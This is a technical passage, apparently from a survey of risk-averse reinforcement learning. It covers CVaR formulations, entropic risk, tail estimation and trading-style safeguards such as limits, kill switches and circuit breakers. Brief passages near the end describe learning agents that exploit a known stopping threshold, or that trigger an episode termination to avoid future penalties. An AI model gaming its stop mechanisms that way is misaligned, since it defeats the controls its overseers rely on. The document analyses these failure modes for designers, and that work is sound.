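The static measure is the easiest to explain to an owner or a regulator, since it is the average cost in the worst α share of trips. To calculate the nested measure, the agent starts at the last step and replaces the uncertain final cost with its CVaR in each state. It then treats those numbers as the uncertain costs of the step before, which gives a Bellman equation:

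V(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + γ CVaR_α(V(s′)) }.

Delage (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making*, derives equations of this kind from properties that finance researchers wanted risk measures to have for other reasons. Translation invariance means that a known cost can be taken outside the risk measure, and positive homogeneity means that the discount factor can be too. Monotonicity ensures that a plan that is better in every situation tomorrow is also better today.

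In the example with six costs, the nested measure is the CVaR of two zeros, which is zero. The owner now accepts the plan both today and tomorrow, but the worst two thirds of trips still cost 3.75 on average. Nesting is therefore not always more cautious.

Over many steps, however, the nested measure can be extremely cautious. Suppose the robot passes ten crossings, each with an independent 10% chance of a one-minute delay. The average total delay is one minute across all trips and 2.85 minutes across the worst tenth. The nested measure at α = 0.1 is ten minutes, because it uses the worst tenth of outcomes at every crossing. It therefore puts all its weight on a trip with delays at all ten crossings, which has a one in ten billion chance of happening.

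Raising α makes the nested measure less cautious, but the α at which it matches the static measure depends on the number of crossings. With ten crossings, the nested measure matches the static figure of 2.85 minutes at α ≈ 0.35, while with twenty the matching value is about 0.44. A reader who sees "α = 0.1" in the description of a nested objective therefore cannot tell what share of trips it protects.

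Under a nested measure, the fictional certification agency requires a deposit today that covers the average deposit it will demand tomorrow in the worst α share of situations. This rule is sensible for one step, but over ten steps each deposit is defined by the next one, which makes the first hard to interpret. Majumdar and Pavone still recommend nested measures for robots that make decisions in sequence. They leave open whether a measure could be both time consistent and easy to interpret.

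As α approaches zero, the nested measure depends only on the worst possible path. This happens once α is below the smallest non-zero transition probability, according to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025). The same paper describes the nested objective as keeping an agent out of catastrophic states, and the static objective as favouring actions that perform better overall.

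The iterated measure is a common shortcut in distributional reinforcement learning, where an agent learns the whole distribution of its future return. Such an agent can easily calculate the CVaR of each action and pick the action with the best one. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) shows how this can go wrong, with an example that uses rewards, so a higher CVaR is better.

At the start, the agent can take an action that earns 2 points with 90% probability and otherwise leads to a state B. At B, it can accept 0 points or gamble, with a 90% chance of gaining 1 point and a 10% chance of losing 2. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of episodes are those that reach B. The gamble averages 0.7 points, so the best plan from the start includes it. But an agent that applies α = 0.1 again at B considers only the loss of 2 and takes the 0 points. Its CVaR over the whole task is then 0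 instead of 0.7. In a version with more random transitions after B, the nested agent accepts a certain loss of 4 at the start to avoid a remote chance of losing 5.

Moghimi and Ku (2025) note in *Beyond CVaR* that the shortcut optimises neither the static nor the nested measure. The resulting policy is risk-averse in some sense, but the designer has no objective to check it against.

People may take the same shortcut. Gagne and Dayan fitted the iterated measure to the choices of 792 people in a two-stage game. It described 40% of the players better than a model based on averages did, and many of these players had an α below 0.2. The game was too simple to show which of the three measures people follow, so designers who learn a risk measure from human behaviour, as Majumdar and Pavone suggest, would need longer tasks to find out.

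### Adding the reward so far to the state

A designer who prefers the static measure can restore the Bellman equation by giving the agent more information. One method starts from the formula that writes CVaR as an optimisation over a threshold. For a return R and a target b, it becomes

max over π of CVaR_α(R) = max over b of { b − (1/α) × min over π of E[max(0, b − R)] }.

With the target b fixed, the agent only has to minimise the average amount by which its return falls below b. This is an ordinary expectation, so the Bellman equation applies. But the amount depends on the total return, so the agent's state must include the reward it has collected so far. Moghimi and Ku explain that in discounted problems the state must also include the discount that applies to the next reward.

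The method makes Gagne and Dayan's agent keep to its plan. With a target of b = 1, taking the certain 0 points at B falls short by 1. Gambling has a 10% chance of falling short by 3, which averages to 0.3, so the agent gambles and achieves the CVaR of 0.7.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required, because the reward so far can take any value in a wide range, the agent has to solve the problem for many targets, and the result is valid for only one α. Moghimi and Ku extend the method to weighted averages of CVaR at different tail fractions. Their algorithm alternates between improving the policy for a fixed target function and updating that function from the learned distribution of returns. They prove that the objective never falls from one round to the next, but not that the algorithm finds the best policy.

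The target also raises a safety concern. Once the robot is certain to finish above b, further losses that leave it above b do not affect its objective. Once it is certain to finish below b, each lost point counts equally, so it maximises its average return. A static CVaR agent therefore stops being risk-averse in episodes that are already going badly. At state B, for example, it behaves as if α were 1. This makes sense for an owner who cares about the total bill, but less sense for a pedestrian who meets the robot after it has already had an accident.

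### Adding the risk level to the state

The other method gives the agent its current risk level instead of its past reward. It relies on the fact that static CVaR does split into steps if α is allowed to change along the way. For a cost Z and a next state s with probability p(s),

CVaR_α(Z) = max over w of Σ w(s) CVaR_α′(Z | s), with α′ = α w(s) / p(s).

An imaginary opponent chooses the weights w(s) to make bad outcomes more likely. The weights must add up to one, and none may exceed p(s)/α.

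In the example with six costs, the opponent puts a weight of 1/4 on the situation with costs of 20, −20 and −20, where α′ becomes 1/3 and CVaR is 20. The remaining 3/4 goes to the other situation, where α′ becomes 1 and CVaR is the plain average, −5/3. The weighted sum is 5 − 1.25 = 3.75, the correct static value. The owner's mistake was to keep α at 2/3 in both situations.

In 2015, Yinlam Chow, Aviv Tamar, Shie Mannor and Marco Pavone proposed an algorithm that adds the risk level to the state and picks the best action for each combination of state and risk level. Since the risk level always lies between 0 and 1, it is easier to cover with a grid than all possible past rewards. The method also seemed to find the best policy for every α in a single run. Many researchers built on it, and one group applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles.

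*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that the method can fail however fine the grid is. In its counterexample, α is 0.5 and the agent starts in one of two equally likely states. In one, it can choose between 0 points for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of losing 50 points and a 60% chance of winning 100. In the other, it receives 10 points whatever it does.

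The agent should take the certain 0, because the worst half of episodes then averages 0 points, compared with −14 for the gamble. The gamble's worst half consists of all the losses of 50 and some of the episodes that earn 10. But the algorithm calculates that the agent can achieve a CVaR of 4, which no policy can achieve.

The table shows where the 4 comes from. It lists each action's weighted average return at three of the weights the opponent could place on the state with the choice.

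| Opponent's weight | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gambles | −14 | 4 | 40 |
| Agent takes the certain 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

In the real problem, the agent commits to a policy and the opponent then picks the most damaging weight. The correct calculation takes the lowest value in each row, −14 and 0, and then the higher of these, which is 0. The algorithm reverses the order by letting the agent choose its action after seeing the opponent's weight, so it takes the highest value in each column and then the lowest of these, which is 4. Moving second is an advantage, so reversing the order can only make the result look better.

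Refining the grid cannot remove this error, because the equation is wrong. The error is also dangerous, because the algorithm overstates how well the agent will do in bad episodes. At a weight of 0.6, the algorithm rates the two actions equally, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid a gamble whose true CVaR is −14.

The formula remains correct for evaluating a fixed policy. The agent's actions are already set, so only the opponent's optimisation remains and there is no second optimisation to swap it with. Engineers can still use the formula to check the tail risk of a finished policy, provided that the policy's actions do not depend on the risk level.

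VaR avoids the problem for a different reason. For returns, it is the highest threshold that the agent misses with probability at most α. When planning, the agent divides this permitted probability of failure among the possible next states. It chooses both the division and its actions to maximise the threshold, so the order of the two maximisations makes no difference. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) reaches a similar result by adding a target to the state and minimising the probability of missing it, which is again an ordinary expectation. VaR is therefore easier to plan with than CVaR, but it ignores how large the worst losses are.

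A related method works for limits on nested risk. Chow and Pavone point out that an agent can break its own limit over time even if the objective and the limit both use time-consistent measures. Their agent therefore carries its remaining risk allowance as part of the state. At every step it chooses an action and a new allowance for each possible next state, so that the current cost plus the nested risk of the new allowances does not exceed the current allowance. As with VaR, the agent makes both choices, with no opponent moving in between.

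### Why one policy cannot serve every risk level

Hau and colleagues showed that the risk-level method fails but did not fully explain when. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the error to conflicting constraints on the risk levels. The levels must match the opponent's true worst-case weights over whole episodes, and the weights must form a valid probability distribution at every step. The levels must also produce the actions the policy actually takes. The algorithm's value is correct if and only if some assignment of risk levels satisfies all these constraints.

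They illustrate this with a task from Hau and colleagues in which one state has three actions. At α = 0.5, the algorithm's policy takes the first action if the risk level in that state is above 0.5 and the second otherwise. The algorithm assumes that the level stays at 0.5, so the agent takes the second action. But the true worst case for that action puts all the weight on this state and raises its risk level to 1, where the policy prescribes the first action, and no assignment of risk levels resolves this contradiction.

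In the same task, no single policy can be best for every α. An agent that starts with α = 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 arrives in the state with a risk level of 0.5 in all three cases, but the best action there is the second for α = 0.25, the third for α = 0.5 and the first for α = 0.75. A policy that receives only the state and the risk level cannot distinguish these cases. Godbout and Durand therefore advise training a separate policy for each risk level of interest. A hospital or a robot operator would have to choose α before training and train again to change it.

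### Tasks without an end

Static CVaR is calculated from the total cost of an episode, so the episode must end. A bank can choose ten days or a year as its horizon, but a robot that works and learns for years has no natural point at which to add up its costs. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, argue that such an agent needs a new kind of measure. They require that the agent be able to calculate the risk from a finite memory and that new observations keep influencing its risk assessments for as long as it runs.

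Rojas and Lee reject static risk measures because an infinite horizon would require the agent to have infinite memory, while a finite one would exclude everything that happens after it. They also reject nested measures, arguing that time consistency stops new observations from changing which of two options is riskier.

Their argument against nested measures is much weaker. Time consistency only requires the agent to prefer an option today if it will prefer that option in every situation that could occur tomorrow. The agent can still change its preference when it learns which situation has occurred. Suppose one ticket pays $3 if a coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. An agent that maximizes expected value prefers the first ticket before the toss and the second once the coin has landed tails, even though expected value is time consistent.

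An ergodic risk measure, as Rojas and Lee define it, is one that the agent can calculate accurately from a recent stretch of its history and that does not enforce time consistency. Their main example is the long-run average of the CVaR of each step's reward:

lim over h → ∞ of (1/h) Σ CVaR_α(Rₙ), summed over steps n = 1 to h.

They test it on a small task in which the agent chooses between a red world and a blue world at every step. In one experiment, they gradually lower α from about 1 to about 0. The agent first learns to stay in the blue world, which is better on average, and later moves to the red world, which has the better tail. In another, the rewards of the two worlds change over time, and the agent keeps finding the one with the higher CVaR. The experiments show that the objective can adapt, but only in a two-state task.

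Applying the measure to harm is harder. Rojas and Lee assume that the agent can get from any state to any other within each task, so that the long-run average doesn't depend on the starting point. That holds for the red and blue worlds but not for a patient who dies or a trader who goes bankrupt. The measure also ignores the order of losses. Ten losing days in a row, which could exhaust a firm's reserves, count the same as ten losing days spread over a year.

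### Exponential utility

Entropic risk handles sequences better than CVaR because the exponential of a sum is a product. In the formula for entropic risk, β > 0 now replaces γ as the degree of risk aversion, since γ is the discount factor here. As exp(β(c₀ + c₁)) equals exp(βc₀) × exp(βc₁), the agent can take each step's cost outside the expectation and work backwards as it would with an average.

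Without discounting, the static and nested versions of entropic risk are identical. For example, with β = 0.1, the two situations in the example with six costs have entropic risks of 9.37 and −1.37. Applying the measure to those two numbers gives 5.38, and so does applying it directly to all six costs. For tasks of fixed length, an optimal policy needs only the current state and the step number, and it never has to randomise. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) sets out the equations, which go back to work by Ronald Howard and James Matheson in 1972.

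The two versions differ when costs are discounted, because entropic risk is not positively homogeneous. Discounting a cost by γᵗ has the same effect as assessing the full cost with a lower risk aversion, βγᵗ. Under the static version with γ = 0.99, risk aversion falls to 37% of its initial value after 100 steps and to less than 0.01% after 1,000, so an agent that runs for years would end up almost indifferent to risk.

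Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, keep β constant and use the nested version instead. In terms of costs, their equation for a fixed policy is

V(s) = c(s) + (γ/β) log E[exp(βV(s′))].

They prove that each application of the equation multiplies the distance between any two estimates of V by at most γ, so repeating it leads to a single solution, even in an endless task. The same holds for the equation that picks the best action, so the optimal value is also unique. This is another reason not to dismiss nested measures for endless tasks, although the proof assumes that the environment does not change. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) studies the nested version for agents that learn from a fixed log.

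The result is again harder to interpret. For a fixed policy, the gap between the nested and static values shrinks in proportion to β as β approaches zero, but it can be large for a strongly risk-averse agent. β also cannot be read as a share of episodes, and it depends on the units. A designer who switches from minutes to seconds has to divide β by 60 to keep the same behaviour.

The nested value is also difficult to learn from experience, because the logarithm of a sample average is a biased estimate and the exponentials can become numerically unstable. Jonnalagadda and colleagues replace the logarithmic term with a lower bound that uses a learned model of the next state. But if that model becomes perfectly accurate, their algorithm's value estimate reduces to an ordinary average plus a term for how unpredictable the next state is. They bound the resulting error, but the bound includes the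 factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 for γ = 0.99. The proof that a unique risk-averse solution exists therefore does not guarantee that the trained agent will find it.

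## Trading practice: backtests, stress tests, limits and kill switches

Training a policy to minimise CVaR also produces an estimate of its tail risk, which may be wrong. Trading firms' risk models can be wrong too, so the firms compare forecasts with actual losses and set limits that apply whatever the models forecast. Both practices are relatively easy in markets because traders can test a strategy on old prices and can usually sell their holdings within a day, advantages that many learning agents lack.

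### Counting the bad days

Suppose a bank's model forecasts that the next day's VaR at α = 0.01 is $10 million. If the bank loses more than that the next day, its risk managers record an exception. An accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, or about a year. The Basel Committee divides the possible results into three zones and multiplies the bank's capital requirement by a larger number as exceptions accumulate. The last three columns give the chance of landing in each zone if losses exceed VaR on 1% of days, as they should, or on 2% or 3%.

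| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier | 1% of days | 2% of days | 3% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

In the red zone, the supervisor may also ban the model. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities and shows that no single cut-off separates good models from bad ones. A cut-off at five exceptions would reject one accurate model in nine, yet accept 44% of the models whose losses exceed VaR twice as often as they should. Testing for rarer events requires more data. For an equally powerful test of a one-in-a-thousand event, a robot company would need 2,500 trips with an unchanged policy.

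Banks have to count exceptions in two ways and report the higher number. One count uses actual profits and losses, and the other uses those the bank would have made if it had kept the previous evening's positions. The second count is there because the model forecasts the loss on a fixed portfolio, while traders buy and sell all day. According to the guidance, a comparison over longer periods would probably not mean much, since portfolios change too much in that time. A reinforcement learning agent has no fixed portfolio to test, because its policy keeps acting.

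### Replaying a strategy on old prices

Firms also backtest the strategy itself, by replaying it on past prices before they trade with real money. This works because a trader's state has two separate parts, the market price x and the trader's own holdings h. In a simple model,

xₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | xₜ), hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + aₜ, and the profit is hₜ₊₁ (xₜ₊₁ − xₜ).

The action aₜ is the number of shares the trader buys. It is added to the holdings and does not appear in the price equation, so one recorded series of prices is enough to calculate what any strategy would have earned.

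In most other problems, the next state depends on the action. A ventilator's log contains the patient's oxygen level after the pressure the nurse set, but not after the pressure a new policy would have set. Medical researchers can estimate the missing outcomes with off-policy evaluation, but its methods need further assumptions.

Even in markets, the price equation holds only for traders who are too small to move prices. The broker Knight Capital violated this assumption one morning in August 2012, when its faulty software sent millions of unintended orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) lists 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. A backtest on that morning's prices therefore uses prices that Knight partly created.

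An optimiser makes the problem worse because it selects the strategy with the highest replayed profit. Suppose a strategy earns 2 cents per share in the replay, but in the real market every 10,000 shares in an order would raise the average price paid by 1 cent per share. The replayed profit grows with the size of the order, so the agent learns to place the largest order allowed. The real profit peaks at 10,000 shares and turns into a loss above 20,000. Training therefore pushes the agent towards the orders for which the replay is least accurate.

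### Ten episodes in a thousand

At α = 0.01, only ten episodes in a batch of 1,000 fall in the tail. If the standard deviation of the tail costs is about equal to their mean, the CVaR estimate has a standard error of roughly 30%, and halving that error takes four times as many episodes. A bank can collect data on the same markets for years, but a learning agent needs a new estimate after every update because its earlier episodes came from an older policy.

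Training on CVaR has the same weakness. The standard method runs a batch of episodes, discards all but the worst α share and adjusts the policy to do better in those. *BCPPO* (2026), a paper on a tail-aware training method, notes that the resulting gradients can become noisier in proportion to 1/α.

The discarded episodes may also be the ones worth learning from. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this "blindness to success" and demonstrate it in a maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32 points. A short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. A longer path avoids the guard and has the better CVaR.

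In one phase of training, 90% of episodes reach neither the target nor the guard, and all of them have the same low return. If the worst 5% of the batch all have the same return, the gradient is zero, because the method weights each episode by how far its return falls below the edge of that tail. An episode that happens to find the long path has a return above the tail, so it doesn't affect the gradient. Greenberg and colleagues prove that with 400 episodes per update, α = 0.05 and a quarter of all episodes tied for the lowest return, the chance that the policy improves within a million updates is below one in ten million.

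The paper proposes two remedies. The agent starts training at α = 1, so that it learns from every episode, and α then falls gradually to its target. Meanwhile, the trainer samples dangerous conditions more often and weights the episodes to correct for this. If guards appear in 80% of training episodes instead of 20%, an episode with a guard counts a quarter as much and an episode without one counts four times as much. In the ideal case, where every sampled episode comes from the tail, the variance of the gradient falls to at most α times its former value. This sampling requires control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator and possible for a car company that chooses its test routes, but not for a hospital, which can't choose how sick its patients are.

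*Return Capping* (2025) keeps every episode but cuts high returns down to a cap, so an episode that reaches the cap counts as a success instead of being discarded. This is consistent with the earlier formula for CVaR with a target b, because minimising the average shortfall of the return R below b is the same as maximising the average of min(R, b). *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds gradients of VaR, which is easier to optimise than CVaR over many steps.

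Caution during exploration can trap an agent too. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) used a version of the same maze and found that when guards were rare enough, a risk-averse agent took neither path. They think it overestimated the cost of the long path and therefore explored too cautiously. Their agent collects data with a separate, optimistic policy that uses the high end of its reward estimates and the low end of its cost estimates. This agent reached the goal, but optimism sends it to places whose danger it does not yet know, which is easier to justify in a simulator than on a pavement.

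### Extrapolating the tail

Insurers and hydrologists have long had to estimate floods and losses larger than any on record. Their method, extreme value theory, uses the moderately bad outcomes to predict the very bad ones. Above a high enough threshold u, the excess over u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution for a wide range of distributions. If a share p of outcomes exceeds u, by m on average, then for any α below p

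CVaR_α ≈ u + m { 1 + [(p/α)^ξ − 1] / ξ }.

The shape parameter ξ describes how heavy the tail is. Suppose 5% of episodes exceed u, by 10 on average, and the designer wants CVaR at α = 0.001. The estimate is u + 69 if ξ = 0.2 and u + 105 if ξ = 0.4. With a thousand episodes, the designer can estimate ξ from 50 excesses instead of relying on a single episode in the tail, but 50 observations give only a rough estimate of ξ, and the CVaR estimate depends heavily on it.

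*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme value theory to tighten a cost constraint, and replays extreme episodes more often during training. Two of its choices look questionable. It sets the threshold at the average cost, although the theory applies only far out in the tail. It also reuses episodes from older policies by multiplying the recorded cost by the ratio of the new policy's action probability to the old one's, so a cost of 100 from an action that the new policy takes half as often enters the data as 50. This correction can keep an average right, but it changes the shape of the tail.

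In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) choose the threshold with a statistical test and use ordinary CVaR when no threshold passes. Their agent has sold a call option with a strike price of 140 on a share that costs 100, and trades the share daily for 63 days to offset what it may owe. About one price path in forty contains a jump, usually upwards. They train one neural network on ordinary CVaR and another on the extrapolated version, both at α = 0.001.

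### Stress tests

A stress test calculates the loss from a disaster, regardless of how likely it is. Banks replay a past crash or invent a new one. Pérez Mendoza and Godin simulated new price paths until they had 3,000 in the worst 0.1% for the option's payoff, which takes about three million paths. On ordinary paths the two networks performed almost identically, with the same average error of −1.31 (a small gain). On the extreme paths, the network trained on ordinary CVaR lost 17.49 on average, and the other lost 10.03.

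That difference is large, but scarce data may not explain it, because the advantage persisted as the number of training paths rose from 50,000 to 400,000. In a separate comparison over four training runs, the extrapolated version learned faster, but both versions ended with similar CVaR at α = 0.001, the measure they were trained to minimise. The stress test covers the paths with the largest payoffs, which are not necessarily those on which a hedger loses most. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn against reading the result as an equal reduction in overall risk.

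Stress tests are still useful because ordinary scores give little warning of rising risk. Tetteh and Fleming trained agents on a navigation task with different numbers of hazards. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27, while the average cost in the worst tenth of episodes rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With sixteen hazards, the return fell to 7 and that cost reached 397. Someone watching only the return would have seen no sign of the problem until the sixteen-hazard run. These are single training runs, however, and the result with two hazards did not fit the pattern.

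### Scoring a forecast of the tail

To compare forecasts, or to train a network to make them, a developer needs a score, computed from the forecast and the outcome, that is lowest on average when the forecast is right. Statisticians call a measure elicitable if such a score exists. The mean is elicitable, with the squared error as its score. VaR is also elicitable, with the score z + max(0, Z − z)/α, where z is the forecast and Z is the actual cost.

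CVaR is not elicitable, and the earlier example with six costs proves it. At α = 2/3, both situations have a CVaR of zero, but an equal mixture of them has a CVaR of 3.75. If a score for CVaR existed, a forecast of zero would have the lowest average score in each situation, and therefore also in the mixture, where the right answer is 3.75.

A developer can get round this by forecasting VaR as well. When z is the VaR, CVaR is the mean of z + max(0, Z − z)/α, so the squared error works again. *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea, 2022) uses such scores to train agents on nested risk measures for trading and portfolio problems. Earlier algorithms had to simulate many possible next steps from every state the agent visited, but with a score, a network can learn from the one that occurred. This matters in markets and medical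 trials, where nobody can rerun the same moment.

Tail data remain scarce even with scoring. At α = 0.01, the term max(0, Z − z)/α is zero in 99 episodes out of 100 and equals 100 times the excess in the other. This is perhaps one reason the Basel Committee sets capital by expected shortfall but still backtests VaR, which only requires counting exceptions.

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) avoids estimating the tail. It compares the costs of recent episodes with a reference distribution that the designer considers safe. If the two differ too much, training ignores the reward and only reduces cost until they match again. On the easiest of the navigation tasks that Tetteh and Fleming also used, constrained policy optimisation kept 26% of late training episodes within the budget, and those episodes had an average return of 19.2. The method of Gao and colleagues kept 99% within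 the budget with a return of 3.7, and SteinGate kept 99% with a return of 9.8.

Tetteh and Fleming found that return collapsed before tail risk was under control, but they trained for a tenth as long as Chemingui and colleagues, who used ten million steps. Short training may therefore explain part of that failure. The results are not directly comparable, though, because the share of episodes within the budget does not measure how far the others exceed it.

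### When the risk number becomes a target

Doubling is an old way to get past a VaR limit. A trader bets $1 on a fair coin, doubles the stake after every loss, and stops after the first win or after ten losses. The trader gains $1 with probability 1,023/1,024 and otherwise loses $1,023. At α = 0.01, the VaR is −$1, which is a gain, so no VaR limit would block the strategy. A trader who does this once each trading day has a 78% chance of going a year without a losing day. The backtest correctly stays green because the VaR forecast is accurate.

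CVaR at the same α is $99, so a CVaR limit could catch the strategy if the estimate includes the rare loss. A sample of 1,000 games has a 38% chance of containing no such loss. Agents can discover doubling on their own, so Pérez Mendoza and Godin cap their agent's position size even though they train it on CVaR.

In 2001, Suleyman Basak and Alexander Shapiro modelled how an investor optimises under a value-at-risk (VaR) limit. The investor insures against moderately bad outcomes but not the worst ones, so the largest losses are larger than they would be without the limit. In their model, limiting the expected size of losses instead removes this incentive.

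Jón Daníelsson and Hyun Song Shin argued that market participants create part of the risk they are trying to measure, and called this endogenous risk. They illustrated it with London's Millennium Bridge, which began to sway when it opened in 2000. Pedestrians adjusted their steps to the swaying, and by stepping together they made it worse. An engineer who assumed that pedestrians step independently would have put the chance of them all stepping together near zero.

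Risk limits can likewise make traders act at the same time. If returns are normally distributed, a firm with a VaR limit of $10 million at α = 0.01 can hold about $430 million of shares when their daily volatility is 1%. If volatility doubles, it can hold only $215 million and has to sell half. When many firms use the same model, they all sell on the same day, prices fall, volatility rises again and the limits force further sales. In August 2007, many American funds with similar computer-driven strategies suffered heavy losses within days. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo suggested that one large fund's hurried sales had pushed the others into selling.

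An agent that optimises a risk estimate can go wrong in similar ways. It may move harm to where the estimate is insensitive to it. SteinGate, for example, gives every episode that exceeds the budget the same value, so with a budget of 25 its safety check treats costs of 26 and 400 alike. Training also selects for errors in the estimate. Suppose a developer tests 20 policies on 1,000 trips each, and every policy hits somebody once in 500 trips on average. At least one policy will have a clean record with 94% probability. If the developer picks that one, its measured risk will be zero even though it is as dangerous as the others.

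Crowding can also occur in reinforcement learning. A delivery company may find that a side alley is the safest route, partly because no robots use it. If the company retrains its whole fleet on that estimate, hundreds of robots will meet in the alley. No single robot is large enough to change the traffic, but because they share a policy, together they affect it much as one large trader affects a market.

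### Limits that do not depend on a forecast

Trading firms therefore also use limits that work when the risk model is wrong. In the United States, the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, makes some of them compulsory. Brokers must have controls that block orders above preset price or size limits, duplicate orders, and orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold. They must review these controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them.

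| Control in trading | What it does | Counterpart in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | Rejects a single order before it reaches the market | Action mask, which removes forbidden actions from the policy's choices |
| Position limit | Caps total holdings | Cost budget |
| Drawdown stop | Closes a strategy after a set loss | Episode termination |
| Kill switch | Disconnects a trading system | Fallback policy |
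| Circuit breaker | Pauses the whole market | Pause for a whole fleet |

Knight Capital was subject to the rule, and its failure shows how each control can exist on paper and still not work. On 1 August 2012, Knight's order router was due to start handling a new type of customer order, but a technician had installed the new software on only seven of the eight servers. The eighth still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried a flag that switched it on. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that tracked when an order was complete, without retesting the old function. The server therefore kept sending orders to the market for customer orders it had already filled. From 212 customer orders, it made more than four million trades in 45 minutes.

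Knight Capital had a pre-trade limit on prices, but it didn't stop the orders because each one was normal on its own. No check compared the number of orders leaving the router with the number entering it. An action mask has the same weakness if it checks one action at a time. It can block a tenfold dose of a drug but will allow ten normal doses in an hour, unless the state includes the record of earlier doses.

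Knight also had a $2 million position limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. Its main monitoring tool displayed positions only after the trades, sent no alerts, did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and nobody acted on them.

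The expected-cost budget of a constrained Markov decision process resembles Knight's monitor more than a position limit, because it measures cost after the fact and adjusts a penalty. One stricter design adds the remaining share of the budget, z, to the agent's state. This share starts at 1 and falls with each cost c, so that zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ/d, where d is the budget. In the version Tetteh and Fleming tested, the agent receives a penalty instead of its reward once z is negative, but it can still act and cause further costs. Pérez Mendoza and Godin build their cap into the last layer of the neural network, so the agent cannot take a larger position. *Tail-Safe Hedging* (2025) also limits how fast a trading agent may change its position.

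Drawdown stops require care when the agent learns from them, because ending an episode early can spare it future penalties. Suppose a late robot faces another 15 points in expected delay penalties, and scraping a parked car ends the episode. Unless the designer adds a penalty for the scrape, hitting the car lets the robot avoid losing those 15 points. In Tetteh and Fleming's experiments, the learner counts no future reward after a true termination, but it does count estimated future reward when an episode runs out of time. If a programmer records a safety stop as a time limit, the learner values the stop as if the trip had continued normally, so the stop does not deter the agent.

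Knight had no procedure for shutting down the router. Its engineers tried to repair the system while it was trading and removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The old function then started on those servers too. In effect, the engineers switched to a fallback policy that nobody had tested under those conditions. McCarthy and colleagues point out that methods that interrupt an agent or block its actions often assume the designer already knows a safe policy or a set of safe actions.

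Circuit breakers deal with failures that affect everyone. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day and again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. The pause gives people time to find out what is happening. A robot company could similarly halt its whole fleet when accidents across the city exceed a threshold, since stopping one robot after its own collision does little if every robot received the same faulty update.

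But traders who expect a halt may change their behaviour. In January 2016, China introduced circuit breakers that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Both halts were triggered on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the system. Many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell before the market shut. An agent that learns the threshold at which it will be stopped may likewise rush to collect reward before reaching it.

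### Whether stopping is safe

Most of these controls depend on an inactive system doing little harm. This is nearly true for a trader who holds only cash, but a ventilator that stops leaves the patient without air, and an aircraft whose controls freeze will not stay level for long. In such cases the fallback has to be a working controller. For a ventilator, this could be standard settings with an alarm, which have to keep the patient alive until a clinician arrives. The designer needs to know how long that takes and in which states the fallback can keep the patient alive for that long.

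Stopping can also fail in markets, because a kill switch prevents new orders but somebody still has to deal with the existing positions. When Knight finally stopped sending orders, it owned unwanted shares worth about $3.5 billion and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own. These positions eventually cost it more than $460 million. It also agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (2013), the first under the market access rule.

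For a hedger, even selling everything may be dangerous. The agent in Pérez Mendoza and Godin's experiment holds shares because it has sold an option. If a kill switch freezes its trading, the hedge gradually stops matching the option as the price moves. If the switch also sells the shares, the agent has no protection against a jump in the price and still owes the buyer of the option. The hedger's safe state, much like the aircraft's, needs constant adjustment.

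Selling also requires buyers, and large sales lower the price. Suppose a fund sells all ten million of its shares once it has lost 5%. If every million shares sold lowers the price by another 1%, the fund receives about 5% less than the current price on average, and its total loss is nearly 10%. On 19 October 1987, American share prices fell by more than 20%. Many large investors were using a strategy called portfolio insurance, which means selling as prices fall, and an official inquiry concluded that their selling had deepened the crash. Each investor's rule would have been sensible if the others had not been using it. A fleet of delivery robots has a similar problem if they all brake at the same signal, because some will stop on tram lines or in front of a hospital entrance.

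## Learning treatment policies from patient records

Each treatment changes what happens to a patient next, so researchers cannot replay patient records the way traders replay past prices. To learn better treatments from hospital records, they have to use other patients' outcomes to infer what would have happened under a different treatment. Whether that works depends largely on why doctors treated those patients differently.

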